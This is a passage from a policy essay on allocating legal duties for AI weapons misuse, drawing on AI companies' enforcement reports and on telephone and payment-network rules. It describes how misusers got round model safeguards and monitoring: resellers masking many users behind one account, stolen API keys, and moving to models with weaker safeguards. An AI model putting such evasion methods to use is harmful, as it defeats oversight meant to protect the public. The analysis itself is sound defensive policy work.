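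When another company starts holding data, customers also have to tell their own clients, amend contracts, and check that company's security. European companies had a further worry, because the CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Farris noted that the act would apply to whatever Anthropic kept. One German practitioner wrote on Reddit that the policy would be a deal-breaker.

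People also tend to find new uses for stored conversations. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission, but a court can still order disclosure, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations. A large store of confidential documents from many companies would also attract spies and thieves. Deleting conversations prevents both later disclosure and theft.

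Strict retention rules may even reduce how much misuse anyone can see, because customers who object can stay on older models without retention or run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no developer looks for misuse. This loss of oversight matters little when the customer is a law firm, whose lawyers are unlikely to be building weapons, but it would matter more for an application with a million anonymous users.

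Supporters of retention answer that privacy controls have improved. In a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali argues that encryption and remote attestation give better guarantees than a written policy. Remote attestation lets a customer verify what software is running on a distant machine. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Appeals seem the hardest because if software suspends a vaccine laboratory by mistake, the laboratory may have to show the AI company its confidential research to regain access.

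Storing data with the customer protects the bank from Anthropic, but it doesn't protect employees from their employer, which now receives alerts about what they ask a chatbot. Some may stop asking about their health or about misconduct at work. A law that encourages these systems should limit alerts to serious misuse and bar employers from using them for anything else.

The argument for privacy is very persuasive for established organisations with legal duties of confidence, but much weaker for a newly registered company that wants a model with dangerous biological abilities. For the most dangerous models, the company running the model should store customer data by default and offer zero data retention only to customers who have proved who they are. Anthropic and OpenAI already require approval for zero data retention, though they choose the criteria themselves.

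### When the customer gets the warning

A rule that holds companies liable only for what they knew would favour the design that gives the developer less information. OpenAI would know that a particular customer had triggered a severe alert, and victims could ask why it kept serving that customer. If Anthropic receives no alert, victims can prove much less about what it knew.

Negligence law handles this better, because a court can ask whether the design was reasonable. Sending the alert to the customer is probably reasonable when the customer is a verified bank with a security team. The bank can identify the employee, lawfully read the conversation and find out within hours whether the question belonged to a real project. If a thief is using the bank's credentials, the bank is the victim and needs the warning most.

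Such a customer is also a good target for deployer liability because it has money to lose and staff who can judge an alert, and the dated alert would show what it knew. Under OpenAI's terms, customers with zero data retention must also do any reporting the law requires. Gogia says that zero data retention has moved the burden of investigation rather than removed it. A court could fairly hold a bank liable for leaving a severe alert about an employee unread for a month.

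The same design fails badly when the customer is the attacker. A group that sets up a company to get access would receive the alerts about its own activity, so it would know it looked suspicious and could move to another service. It could also delete the evidence, because it would control the storage and the keys. Approval procedures make this less likely, but a patient group could buy or infiltrate a business that has already passed them, and a single employee who handles the alerts could hide those about their own activity.

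OpenAI's arrangement works better because OpenAI can suspend the customer based on the category and severity alone. OpenAI can also have people read flagged conversations, but this is less useful here because it must first warn the customer in writing. American wiretap law handles a similar problem by letting investigators listen under a court order and notify the target later. A statute could likewise allow delayed notice when a judge finds good reason to suspect that the customer itself is planning an attack.

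The law could let verified customers keep their conversations to themselves but still require three things for the most severe alerts. The company running the detector would receive the alert's category and severity, as OpenAI does. The customer would have to explain the alert within a day or lose access, much as AWS already suspends customers who ignore its questions. The customer would also have to preserve the conversations behind the alert. The detector could give the company running it a digital fingerprint of those records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. If the records were missing when victims sued, a court could presume that they would have counted against the customer.

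## What companies' enforcement reports show about who catches misuse

In September 2026, Anthropic published eleven cases of people using its models for weapons-related work, and it did not credit an outside tip for any of them. Developers seem to catch most of the weapons misuse that becomes public, but they also write most of the public reports, and a cloud provider or application deployer may catch misuse without telling anyone.

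### What the companies count

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six concern conventional weapons. In four, people in Yemen, China and Russia worked on weapons such as guided rockets and drones, and in the other two they procured goods or gathered intelligence. Five more concern biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before. The report places another case, in which someone linked to Iran used Claude to recommend US naval targets, outside its weapons chapter, so the number of weapons cases depends partly on how the company sorts them.

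OpenAI's recent reports cover scams and propaganda, not weapons. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a network in Cambodia, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a propaganda operation. In October, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* added two more propaganda operations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests for user data and reports of child sexual abuse material, but not for banned accounts or weapons cases.

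Google's reports focus on hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had a February edition, covering the last quarter of 2025, and another in May. The reports draw on activity in Gemini, Google's own model, and on the work of Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins for victims. Mandiant's work lets Google find some misuse even if the attacker used an open-weight model that nobody was monitoring. One report in the series also covers misuse of other companies' AI tools, according to Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page. In May, Google reported finding an attacker with a tool for exploiting an unknown software flaw. Google believes the attacker developed the tool with AI, and says finding it may have prevented a large attack.

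The largest known group of weapons-related cases at OpenAI became public through the press. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), OpenAI learned in the summer of 2025 that hundreds of users were asking ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* notes that the law did not require it to. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons and that it refers credible, real-world dangers to the police.

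Many of those users may have just been curious. Still, OpenAI told the authorities about both propaganda operations in its October 2026 report, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts* (2026). It is hard to see why propaganda should be reported to the authorities more readily than questions about biological weapons.

### Ten documented cases

The table includes three cases that do not involve weapons, because they show how other layers find misuse. "Not stated" means the published account omits this information, though the company may still have told someone.

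| Misuse | Where someone noticed it | What prompted the discovery | Action | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided-rocket software, Yemen | Anthropic, the developer | Internal investigation | Banned accounts | Public and private partners |
| Military drone software, Russia | Anthropic, the developer | Internal investigation | Banned accounts | Not stated |
| Buying goods for Russian defence customers | Anthropic, the developer | Not stated | Banned the account and watched for new ones | Not stated |
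| Virus research through a reseller | Anthropic, the developer | Classifier, then analysts | Banned accounts and helped close relay networks | Affected AI companies and governments |
| Toxin research for state programmes (two cases) | Anthropic, the developer | Not stated | Banned accounts for evading regional limits | Not stated |
| Questions about poisons and biological weapons | OpenAI, the developer | Not stated; the press made it public | Banned users | No authorities, according to Pearl |
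| Data theft and extortion, partly with stolen access to Claude | Anthropic, the developer | Not stated | Banned accounts | Governments, industry partners and victims |
| Sexual images made with stolen access to Azure OpenAI | Microsoft, the cloud provider | Misuse of customers' keys | Sued the group | A US court, through the lawsuit |
| Investment and romance scams, Cambodia | WhatsApp, another platform | WhatsApp's tip to OpenAI | Banned accounts | Industry partners and authorities |

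### What led to the weapons cases

Anthropic clearly explains what first drew its attention in only one of the eleven weapons cases. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Together, these facts led Anthropic to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every related request.

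Following a lead from a classifier, analysts uncovered a reseller platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform normally used a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic would ordinarily have had no stored conversations to examine.

In the two toxin cases, the classifier did not block most of the work. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known catastrophic weapons, but these researchers were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned them for evading its regional limits. It does not name the researchers or their institutions in any of the biological cases, and does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

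Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone cannot guard against misuse in advanced biology, and that it also needs information about accounts and institutions and some data retention. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because its retention rules had annoyed customers, but the toxin cases do support the need for account information. They also strengthen the case for customer checks by whichever company sells the access.

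Companies also need to connect accounts run by the same group, because one account viewed alone may look harmless. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone group, which used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

### The stolen Azure accounts

Microsoft's case is the clearest example of a cloud provider catching misuse, although it did not involve weapons. Application firms connect to a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that people were using customers' keys for its Azure OpenAI service to produce illicit content. It then found that they had stolen the keys from public websites.

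Microsoft sued ten people in December 2024 and announced in February 2025 that it was naming the main developers of the group's tools (*Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, 2025). Its proposed amended complaint names four defendants and leaves the others anonymous. The complaint accuses the group of producing sexual images, including some of celebrities who had not consented.

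Microsoft issued the keys and ran the service, so it was in a good position to investigate. A rule that made only the developer, OpenAI, responsible would not have covered Microsoft, which had the relevant records.

Anthropic also found attackers using stolen keys on its service in 2026. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and a criminal group used a stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic says the thieves got all of these keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems. A stolen key makes the attacker look like the customer, and a safety identifier may not help because the attacker can make one up.

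The customer may be the first to notice that its key has been stolen, because it receives a larger bill. The law could reasonably require application deployers to monitor their spending, which costs little. If a tutoring firm normally spends $50 a day on a model and suddenly spends $2,000, an automatic spending limit would stop the thief by the next morning at the latest. But strict liability for everything done with a firm's key would often punish the victim of a theft. A negligence standard is fairer, because a court could distinguish a firm that left its key on a public web page from one that lost it when a supplier was hacked.

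### Why the other layers are missing

No application deployer, gateway or host of open-weight models discovered any of the cases in the table, but these companies may catch weapons misuse without reporting it publicly. A small firm that sees a frightening message will probably just close the account. It has no research team to write up the case, no legal duty to publish it, and good reason to fear that customers would associate its product with terrorism. Larger hosts may also have promised their customers confidentiality.

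The absence of published evidence weakens any claim that cloud providers and application firms already catch misuse well. A cloud provider that opposes new duties on the ground that it already does so should have to show evidence, even if only privately to a regulator. So should an application firm that says it could never detect an attacker.

We can learn even less from the absence of reported cases involving open-weight models. One Chinese researcher in Anthropic's weapons cases ran a separate model on an internal network alongside Claude. Anthropic could describe what the researcher asked Claude, but an outside company would not normally see what users ask a privately run model. Reports will therefore make closed models look relatively more dangerous than they are, because only closed models have a developer monitoring their use.

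The resellers in Anthropic's cases were intermediaries too, and they had no interest in reporting their customers. One account that looked like a single user was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom drafted an entire grant application on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. A duty to catch misuse will not work on a company whose business depends on avoiding the rules, so its supplier has to find it and cut it off.

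### What the numbers cannot tell us

Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. The published cases also depend on where the company looked. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Every biological case it has published involves someone evading its regional limits. We can learn a good deal from these cases about foreign researchers, but very little about a lone attacker like the one at Tumbler Ridge.

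Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), about 16 times the 690,000 it reported for the same months a year earlier (Anthropic, 2025). Neither total separates bans for weapons-related misuse from bans for spam, fraud or use from a forbidden country. Anthropic also doesn't say how many accounts it had, so outsiders can't calculate what share it banned.

One actor can also use many accounts, so the number of banned accounts can overstate how many actors were stopped. The Chinese AI company Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days. Banning those accounts would add 5,380 to the total but stop only one company.

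Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. In the previous six months, it reversed 1,700 out of 52,000, or about 3%, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. Either the company made more mistakes or it got better at correcting them. The true error rate is unknown because most banned users never appealed, and many presumably knew why they had lost their accounts.

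Missed cases are harder to count. If a developer finds 40 dangerous users, there may be 41 in all or 4,000. If two layers searched independently, a method biologists use to count wild animals could help estimate the total. Suppose an application firm searches the same population and finds 30 dangerous users, including 12 the developer also found. The developer has then found 40% of the firm's cases. If it has also found 40% of all dangerous users, there are about 100. Together the two companies have found 58 and missed about 42.

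Both companies probably catch mainly careless users, which would make this estimate too low. It would still be much better than the current guesswork, but it requires reports from more than one layer. A regulator could collect these reports in confidence, including the date of each serious alarm, the layer that raised it, and whether the user came back.

Reports of child sexual abuse material show what a legal duty to report can produce. From January to June 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse and Anthropic made 15,079. Nobody can give comparable figures for weapons. But weapons reports would be harder to standardise, because 84% of Anthropic's reports came from automatically matching files to known images, and there is no equivalent list of dangerous questions.

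### Where banned users go

The operator of the reseller platform regained access to Claude within days of the bans, and within weeks it was developing the platform from accounts under new identities. The platform also began using other companies' models, which had looser safeguards, for biology questions that Claude would refuse. The virus research continued. Anthropic had caught the operator, cut off its accounts, and told governments and affected AI companies, but could not keep the operator from using Claude.

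Other users already have alternatives when a company bans them. The group in Yemen had built an offline simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a growing number of people who appeared to be using several AI models for one operation. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, was copying the hacking abilities of American models. It gave up on Anthropic's Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another company's leading model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

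A safeguard can reduce the danger even if the user moves to another model. Anthropic's classifiers confined one researcher working on bird flu to its weakest models for several weeks. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them, but Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards, so its estimate calls for some caution. Still, the case suggests that courts should consider how much help the user lost, rather than treat a safeguard as worthless merely because the user found another model.

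### Sharing alerts between companies

A ban would be more effective if other companies knew about it. Companies already exchange some warnings. WhatsApp's tip led OpenAI to the Cambodian scammers, and Anthropic told other AI companies when people in its weapons cases were using their services. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it warned any application firm or cloud provider about a particular end user, which is the warning the tutoring firm would need.

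The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a more formal arrangement in March 2025. Its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models. The arrangement is voluntary. Because the members are large developers and cloud companies, a small application firm or an independent gateway would not receive this information through the Forum unless a member passed it on.

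Useful alerts must also identify the person, and safety identifiers differ between applications. An email address or payment card would work better, but sharing those exposes personal information. Companies could instead compare scrambled versions of the addresses, and a carefully designed system would reveal only the matches. Someone who used a new address and card would still avoid a match.

American law makes it easier for companies to share a user's identity than the evidence against that user. Where the Stored Communications Act applies, a provider generally may not volunteer the contents of a customer's messages to others, including other companies. The emergency exception covers only disclosure to the government, though a provider may also disclose contents where necessary to protect its own rights or property. The act lets a provider give another company account records, such as a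 name and address. A developer might be able to tell a rival whom it banned without being able to share the messages that led to the ban. The California judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases was not persuaded that the act covers ChatGPT, so this obstacle may be smaller than companies have assumed.

Competition law is another concern, because rivals can usually exchange narrow safety warnings, but an agreement to refuse the same customer looks more like a boycott. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies protection for sharing technical signs of hacking, but it was not written for biology questions, and Congress let it lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. In Europe, a company needs a legal basis to pass on personal data, and stricter rules apply to data about criminal offences.

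These obstacles also protect people from mistakes. If Anthropic had automatically shared every ban in the first half of 2026, other companies would have received at least 42,000 bans that it later reversed. A vaccine researcher could have lost access to every leading model because one classifier was wrong. Companies should therefore share only serious alarms that a trained person has reviewed, and recipients should check their own records before acting. A company that reverses a ban should have to send a correction. A narrow legal protection for companies that follow these steps would remove much of the current uncertainty, and it could cover warnings to hosts, application firms and rival developers.

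## What telephone networks show about making carriers responsible

American telephone companies already have to do much of what AI companies do voluntarily. Each company that carried an illegal call must tell investigators where it came from, and if a company refuses, others may have to stop accepting its calls. Regulators built this system because the callers were hard to find and seldom paid their fines. People who plan attacks with AI are likely to pose the same problem.

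### The route of a robocall

Suppose a fraud ring abroad wants to play a recorded message to a million Americans. It hires a calling service, which hands the calls to a local telephone company, the originating carrier. Intermediate carriers then pass the calls along without dealing with the caller. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, calls the first US carrier to receive a call from abroad a "gateway provider". "Entry carrier" is clearer here because an AI gateway does a different job. Finally, a terminating carrier such as Verizon rings the victim's phone.

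| In the telephone network | What it can know | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The purpose of the call | User |
| Calling service | Its client and the recording | Application deployer |
| Originating carrier | The calling service's account and numbers | The company that sells the application its access, such as a gateway or cloud provider |
| Intermediate carrier | Which carrier sent the call | A gateway that takes requests from another reseller |
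| Entry carrier | Which foreign carrier sent the call | The first domestic company to sell access to a foreign reseller |
| Terminating carrier | Calling patterns across many carriers | The company that runs the model |

Telephone rules are a useful guide to the duties of companies that sell or pass on access to AI models. They are a poor guide to whether a developer should be liable for a dangerous answer, because phone companies carry their callers' words and do nothing like training a model that writes its own answers.

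### From immunity to duties

A common carrier, such as a railway or a telephone company, must serve anyone who pays the standard price. In return, American courts rarely held telephone companies responsible for what their customers said. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974), a customer used rented equipment to play callers a recording that defamed a bishop. The bishop complained, but the company left the line connected. New York's highest court held that the company was not liable because it had not published the message.

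This immunity made sense because it seemed unfair to blame a company for carrying a call it had no right to refuse, and few people wanted the telephone company to listen in. But in 1992 the FCC decided that a carrier could be liable for junk faxes if it was heavily involved in sending them, or knew of the illegal use and did nothing. Some people now propose a similar rule for AI companies, under which a company would be liable only if it knew about the misuse and carried on.

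Internet calling then made it cheap to place millions of calls and to display a false number, and punishing the callers did not work well. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), the government collected no fines in 2024 under the section of the law that covers most illegal robocalls. Between 2018 and 2024, the FCC referred ten such cases to the Justice Department over unpaid fines.

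The TRACED Act of 2019 made carriers adopt a system for signing calls. The FCC has since added duties, and the law firm Mintz (2026) describes the agency's recent enforcement as shifting from callers to the carriers that let them onto the network.

### Vouching for the caller

Under the signing system, STIR/SHAKEN, the originating carrier attaches a digital signature to each call. The signature shows the terminating carrier which company vouches for the caller ID and how much that company knows. An "A" means the carrier knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A "B" means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right. A "C" means it has no relationship with the caller, as often happens with foreign calls. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2023) introduced a rule that generally requires the first intermediate carrier to sign any call that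 arrives unsigned.

The grade reflects what the carrier knows about the caller, not the content of the message, so a fraudster with a properly registered number can get an A.

AI safety identifiers lack such a grade. OpenAI may receive codes that look alike for a student whose school has confirmed their identity and for someone who signed up a minute ago with a throwaway email address. The tutoring firm could add a grade for how well it had checked each user. A company running a model with dangerous abilities could then refuse the riskiest requests from users with a low grade, without learning anyone's name.

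### The fake Biden calls

The Lingo case shows what can go wrong with such grades. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received 9,581 calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in it. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls from Voice Broadcasting. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corp., which was under the same ownership, and Life sent 3,978 of the calls through Lingo Telecom. The caller ID showed a number connected to a former state party official who had nothing to do with the calls.

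Lingo gave all 3,978 calls an A without ever checking whether Life had the right to use that number. It relied instead on a one-page, tick-box form from 2021, in which Life promised to identify its customers and verify their numbers. The FCC rejected this arrangement because it shifted all the responsibility to Life.

Regulators will probably take a similar view of AI companies' contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic make application firms promise that their users will follow the rules. That promise helps settle disputes between the companies, but it isn't evidence that anyone has checked the users.

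Tracing worked quickly in this case. An industry group identified Lingo, Lingo named Life, and Life named Voice Broadcasting and Kramer within 17 days of the calls. The FCC told all American carriers that they could block Lingo's calls if Lingo did not deal with the illegal traffic within 48 hours.

The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified. Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024. The settlement also required Lingo to check each customer's identity against independent records and to give an A rating only to calls from numbers it had issued itself (Mintz, 2024). If Lingo earned a cent a call, it made about $40 from the 3,978 calls, so even the reduced penalty gave it a strong reason to be more careful.

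Kramer's own fine was $6 million, which was still unpaid when the FCC referred the case to the Justice Department in December 2024. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025. If the rules had held only the wrongdoer responsible, Lingo would have had no reason to change how it signed calls.

### The list, the neighbours and the 24-hour deadline

Carriers must also register in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database and describe how they prevent illegal calls. Other carriers may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't listed, so removal cuts a company off from American phones. Companies must renew their filings by March 1 each year. Since February 2026, the base fine for false information has been $10,000 per violation, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Announces March 1, 2026 Robocall Mitigation Recertification Deadline*.

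Each carrier must know its upstream provider, the company that hands it calls. Under the current rule, the carrier must take "reasonable and effective steps" to make sure that company isn't sending a high volume of illegal traffic. Originating carriers have a separate duty to know their customers.

The FCC placed the strictest duties first on the carriers that bring foreign calls into the country. From 2022, these carriers had to check the foreign companies sending them calls, answer tracing requests within 24 hours, and block illegal traffic when the FCC told them to (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Imposes Robocall Obligations on Gateway Providers*, 2022). In 2023, the FCC extended versions of these duties to carriers throughout the chain.

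Tracing starts with the person who received the call and works backwards. The recipient's carrier names the company that sent it the call, that company names the one before it, and so on. With a 24-hour deadline at each step, investigators can trace a call through five carriers in at most five days if they all answer.

On November 13, 2026, the FCC removed eight companies from the database because they had ignored repeated tracing requests. Other carriers had two days to block all traffic from those companies, according to *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026).

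Federal regulations published in the eCFR also let a terminating carrier block a pattern of calls that is highly likely to be illegal without being liable under the communications rules. In return, the carrier must have people oversee the blocking, offer a way to complain, and stop once it knows the calls are probably lawful. It may never block a 911 call under these powers. This is a good model for AI companies that suspend a customer after another company's warning, because it would protect the suspending company from liability and give the customer a way to regain access.

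### What the rules have achieved

Carriers now sign far more calls than they did a year ago. TransNexus, which sells anti-robocall software, reports in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) that 54.8% of the calls its customers received that month were signed, up from 38.0% in September 2025 and the highest share it has seen. TNS (2026), another vendor, found that the seven largest carriers sign about 85% of the calls they send to other carriers, while the rest sign about 20%.

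The grade in a call's signature gives some indication of whether the call is a robocall. TransNexus identified 1.6% of A-grade calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-grade calls. But the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. These carriers either check badly or don't care, and robocallers have reason to seek them out.

It is much harder to show that Americans receive fewer robocalls. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimated that they received about 58.5 billion in 2019, 46 billion in 2020 and 53 billion in 2024, including lawful calls such as appointment reminders. The total fell when many call centres closed during the pandemic, before the main call-signing deadline in June 2021, and later rose again.

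Complaints to the FCC give a slightly better sign. From 2021 to 2024, complaints about false caller ID fell 49%, from 57,075 to 29,180, while complaints about sales calls to people on the Do Not Call list fell only 25%. The difference suggests that call signing reduced the use of false numbers, since both figures should have fallen by similar amounts if people had merely grown tired of complaining. Fraudsters' move to text messages could explain part of the difference.

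Some callers probably just moved to less careful carriers. The seven largest carriers' share of unwanted robocalls fell from 8% in the first half of 2022 to 2% a year later, according to TNS data that GSMA (2023) published. TNS credits signing for the drop, but the other carriers' share must have risen from 92% to 98%, and the total number of unwanted robocalls may not have fallen.

The removals are also less impressive than their number suggests. Keith reports that the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025. A July 2026 FCC statement attributes nearly 1,400 removals the previous summer to deficient filings, so most of these companies were removed over paperwork. Many may have carried few or no illegal calls.

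The problem seems to lie with a much smaller group. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites one company's analysis, which found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it examined, while the database listed 10,872 companies in April 2026. Removing the 25 worst carriers might have done more good than removing 1,400 others.

### Why carriers kept taking bad traffic

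In 2026 the FCC proposed replacing the upstream rule, which it said had fallen short because carriers earn money from each call they accept, so some do not ask basic questions about who is sending it. In one case, carriers learned from repeated tracing requests that a company called SK Teleco was a source of scam calls, but they kept accepting its traffic.

The proposal would require a carrier to identify anyone who owns at least 10% of an upstream company, confirm that the company's address is a real place of business, speak to one of its leaders, and monitor its calls. The FCC does not appear to have adopted this rule yet.

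The FCC argues that carriers can check one another more thoroughly than they can check the public, because the United States has about 11,000 registered providers but 471 million telephone connections. Similarly, a company that runs an AI model can't interview a billion users, but it can find out who owns each gateway and reseller that sends it thousands of requests a day. The reseller in Anthropic's virus cases would have found it harder to operate if each new resale account had required a verified owner and a conversation.

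Banned companies come back under new names in both industries. The industry tracing group told the FCC that some apparently separate carriers seem to be run by the same people. The proposal would make carriers compare each new company with those they have already cut off. AI companies that sell access should do the same.

### What carries over to AI

Tracing would suit AI gateways and resold access well, largely because no one has to read a conversation. Suppose a cloud provider's software raises a serious alarm about a request that came through two gateways. The provider asks the second gateway which customer sent a request of that size at that time. The second gateway names the first, the first names the tutoring firm, and the firm looks up the student. If each step takes up to 24 hours, the provider can identify the firm within two days and the student can be found within three.

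Gateways could do this tracing with records of each request's time, size, sender and safety identifier, and OpenRouter already records the size and timing by default. A tracing duty is therefore compatible with zero data retention. Three days is too slow if the user seems ready to act, so the law should set a deadline of an hour or two for the most urgent alarms.

AI regulation could also borrow the telephone networks' practice of refusing to connect certain companies. A regulator could list the companies allowed to resell access to models with dangerous abilities, and bar hosts from serving resellers that ignore tracing requests. The telephone list shows that registration alone achieves little. The FCC is examining whether some filings are dummies that bad actors can use to start sending calls quickly. An AI list should be short, require real checks before a company joins, and leave out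 companies whose recipe apps or hotel assistants use ordinary models.

The law should also forbid companies from removing identifying information. Older telephone lines can't carry signatures, and TransNexus suspects in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* that some carriers route calls over them to hide who signed them. An AI gateway could do the same by deleting safety identifiers or giving every user the same one. Requiring gateways to pass them on would cost little, since Vercel already does it.

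### Where the comparison fails

Carriers mostly judge calls by their source and pattern. Thousands of very short calls from one number look suspicious whatever is said on them, and federal wiretap law generally prevents carriers from listening in. Similar pattern checks would help find an AI reseller that hides dozens of customers behind one account. They would probably miss a person who asks twenty questions about toxic chemicals over a month, because the number and timing of those questions are ordinary. Catching that person requires examining the text. The company running the model already processes the text, so it needs a duty to monitor it, and telephone law doesn't supply one.

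Telephone tracing also usually starts when someone receives an unwanted call and complains. A weapons question goes only to a model, so there is no recipient to complain, and tracing must start with an automated alarm. If the alarm fails, the first complaint may come after an attack. Tracing can then help to convict the attacker and divide the losses, but it can't prevent the harm, whereas tracing a robocaller can still stop the remaining calls.

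A robocaller must use the American telephone network to reach Americans, so carriers acting together can shut the caller out. Someone seeking help with a weapon needs only a capable model, and may still be able to download an open-weight one if every major company refuses. Rules for companies that pass on access to models therefore protect the public only to the extent that closed models are more dangerous than open ones.

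The most important difference between scam calls and weapons misuse is the size of the harm. Suppose a million scam calls cause $1 million in losses. A rule that stops 80% of them saves $800,000, and the regulator can see the improvement within months and adjust the rule. Now suppose ten people a year seek a model's help with a weapon that could do $10 billion of damage. Stopping eight of them would be a great improvement, but either of the other two could still do as much damage as 10 billion scam calls. The regulator also couldn't learn much from the number of attacks, because years may pass without one whether or not the rule works. It would have to test the system instead, for example by sending test alarms through the chain of companies and timing each company's response.

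American telephone rules do little to compensate victims of illegal calls. EPIC and the National Consumer Law Center (2022) asked the FCC to make carriers pay for consumers' losses from calls they knew or should have known were illegal. The FCC does not appear to have done so, but Singapore now makes telephone companies cover some scam losses. Lingo's $1 million was a civil penalty, which goes to the government. Voters and the League of Women Voters had to sue for damages themselves, as CyberScoop reported.

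## What payment networks show about dividing losses

Telephone rules mostly establish who must act against a crime, while payment rules also establish who bears the loss, usually without a lawsuit. Card companies have refined their rules over decades, and governments are now extending similar ones to scams that begin with a text message or an online advertisement.

### The route of a card payment

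Suppose a customer pays $50 at an online shop. The shop, or merchant, sends the card details to its own bank, the acquirer. The acquirer passes them to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which asks the customer's bank, the issuer, to approve the payment. If the customer later reports fraud, the issuer can often take the $50 back from the acquirer, which then takes it from the merchant. If the merchant has disappeared, the acquirer usually bears the loss, so it has good reason to check merchants before signing them up.

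| In a card payment | What it does | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Sells to the public | Application deployer |
| Acquirer | Signs up merchants and answers for them | The company that sells the application its access, such as a cloud provider or gateway |
| Network | Writes the rules and connects the banks | A developer whose usage policy applies on every host |
| Issuer | Knows the cardholder and approves each payment | None |

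The issuer has verified the cardholder's identity before any purchase. No AI company specialises in knowing the end user, so the tutoring firm has to do the work of both merchant and issuer. A developer is also only loosely comparable to a card network, because it makes the product that may cause the harm, while Visa only processes the payment.

### How acquirers answer for their merchants

Visa disciplines merchants through their acquirers. Each month it adds up the fraud reports and disputes on an acquirer's online and other remote payments, then divides the total by the number of payments settled. According to Visa (2025), a ratio of 0.5% is "above standard" for an acquirer and 0.7% is "excessive". If the acquirer stays below both limits, Visa looks for individual merchants with excessive ratios. In the United States, Canada, the EU and Asia-Pacific, the merchant limit fell from 2.2% to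 1.5% on April 1, 2026, and applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month.

Visa charges $8 for each fraud report or dispute at a merchant it classes as excessive, after a grace period for a first breach, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* by the payment processor Checkout.com. An American merchant with 200,000 payments and 3,200 fraud reports and disputes a month has a ratio of 1.6%, which was within the limit before April but would now cost $25,600 a month. Mastercard will merge its own fraud and dispute programmes on April 1, 2027, according to ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard GMAP Compliance for Merchant Portfolios*.

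A separate rule covers illegal sales. Mastercard's June 2025 rulebook (Mastercard, 2025) requires acquirers to ensure that their merchants sell nothing illegal and nothing that Mastercard thinks could damage its brand. An acquirer that does not promptly stop a violation after a warning may have to pay for an audit. Mastercard can also charge it $200,000 per merchant, or $2,500 a day if the acquirer proves that the violation began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice. Because the daily charge would reach $200,000 at 80 days, an acquirer pays less if it catches a violation early and has records showing when it began.

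Since July 24, 2026, Mastercard has also required acquirers to start investigating a merchant within 72 hours of certain signs of a scam, according to *Beyond Compliance* (2026), by the credit-reporting company Equifax. For a merchant with six months of history or less, scam reports from two different issuers are enough to trigger an investigation. If the acquirer confirms the scam, it must cut the merchant off immediately. According to LegitScript, a company that monitors merchants, those that lose their accounts for breaking the card networks' rules go into a database covering the previous five years, which can make it hard for them to find another acquirer.

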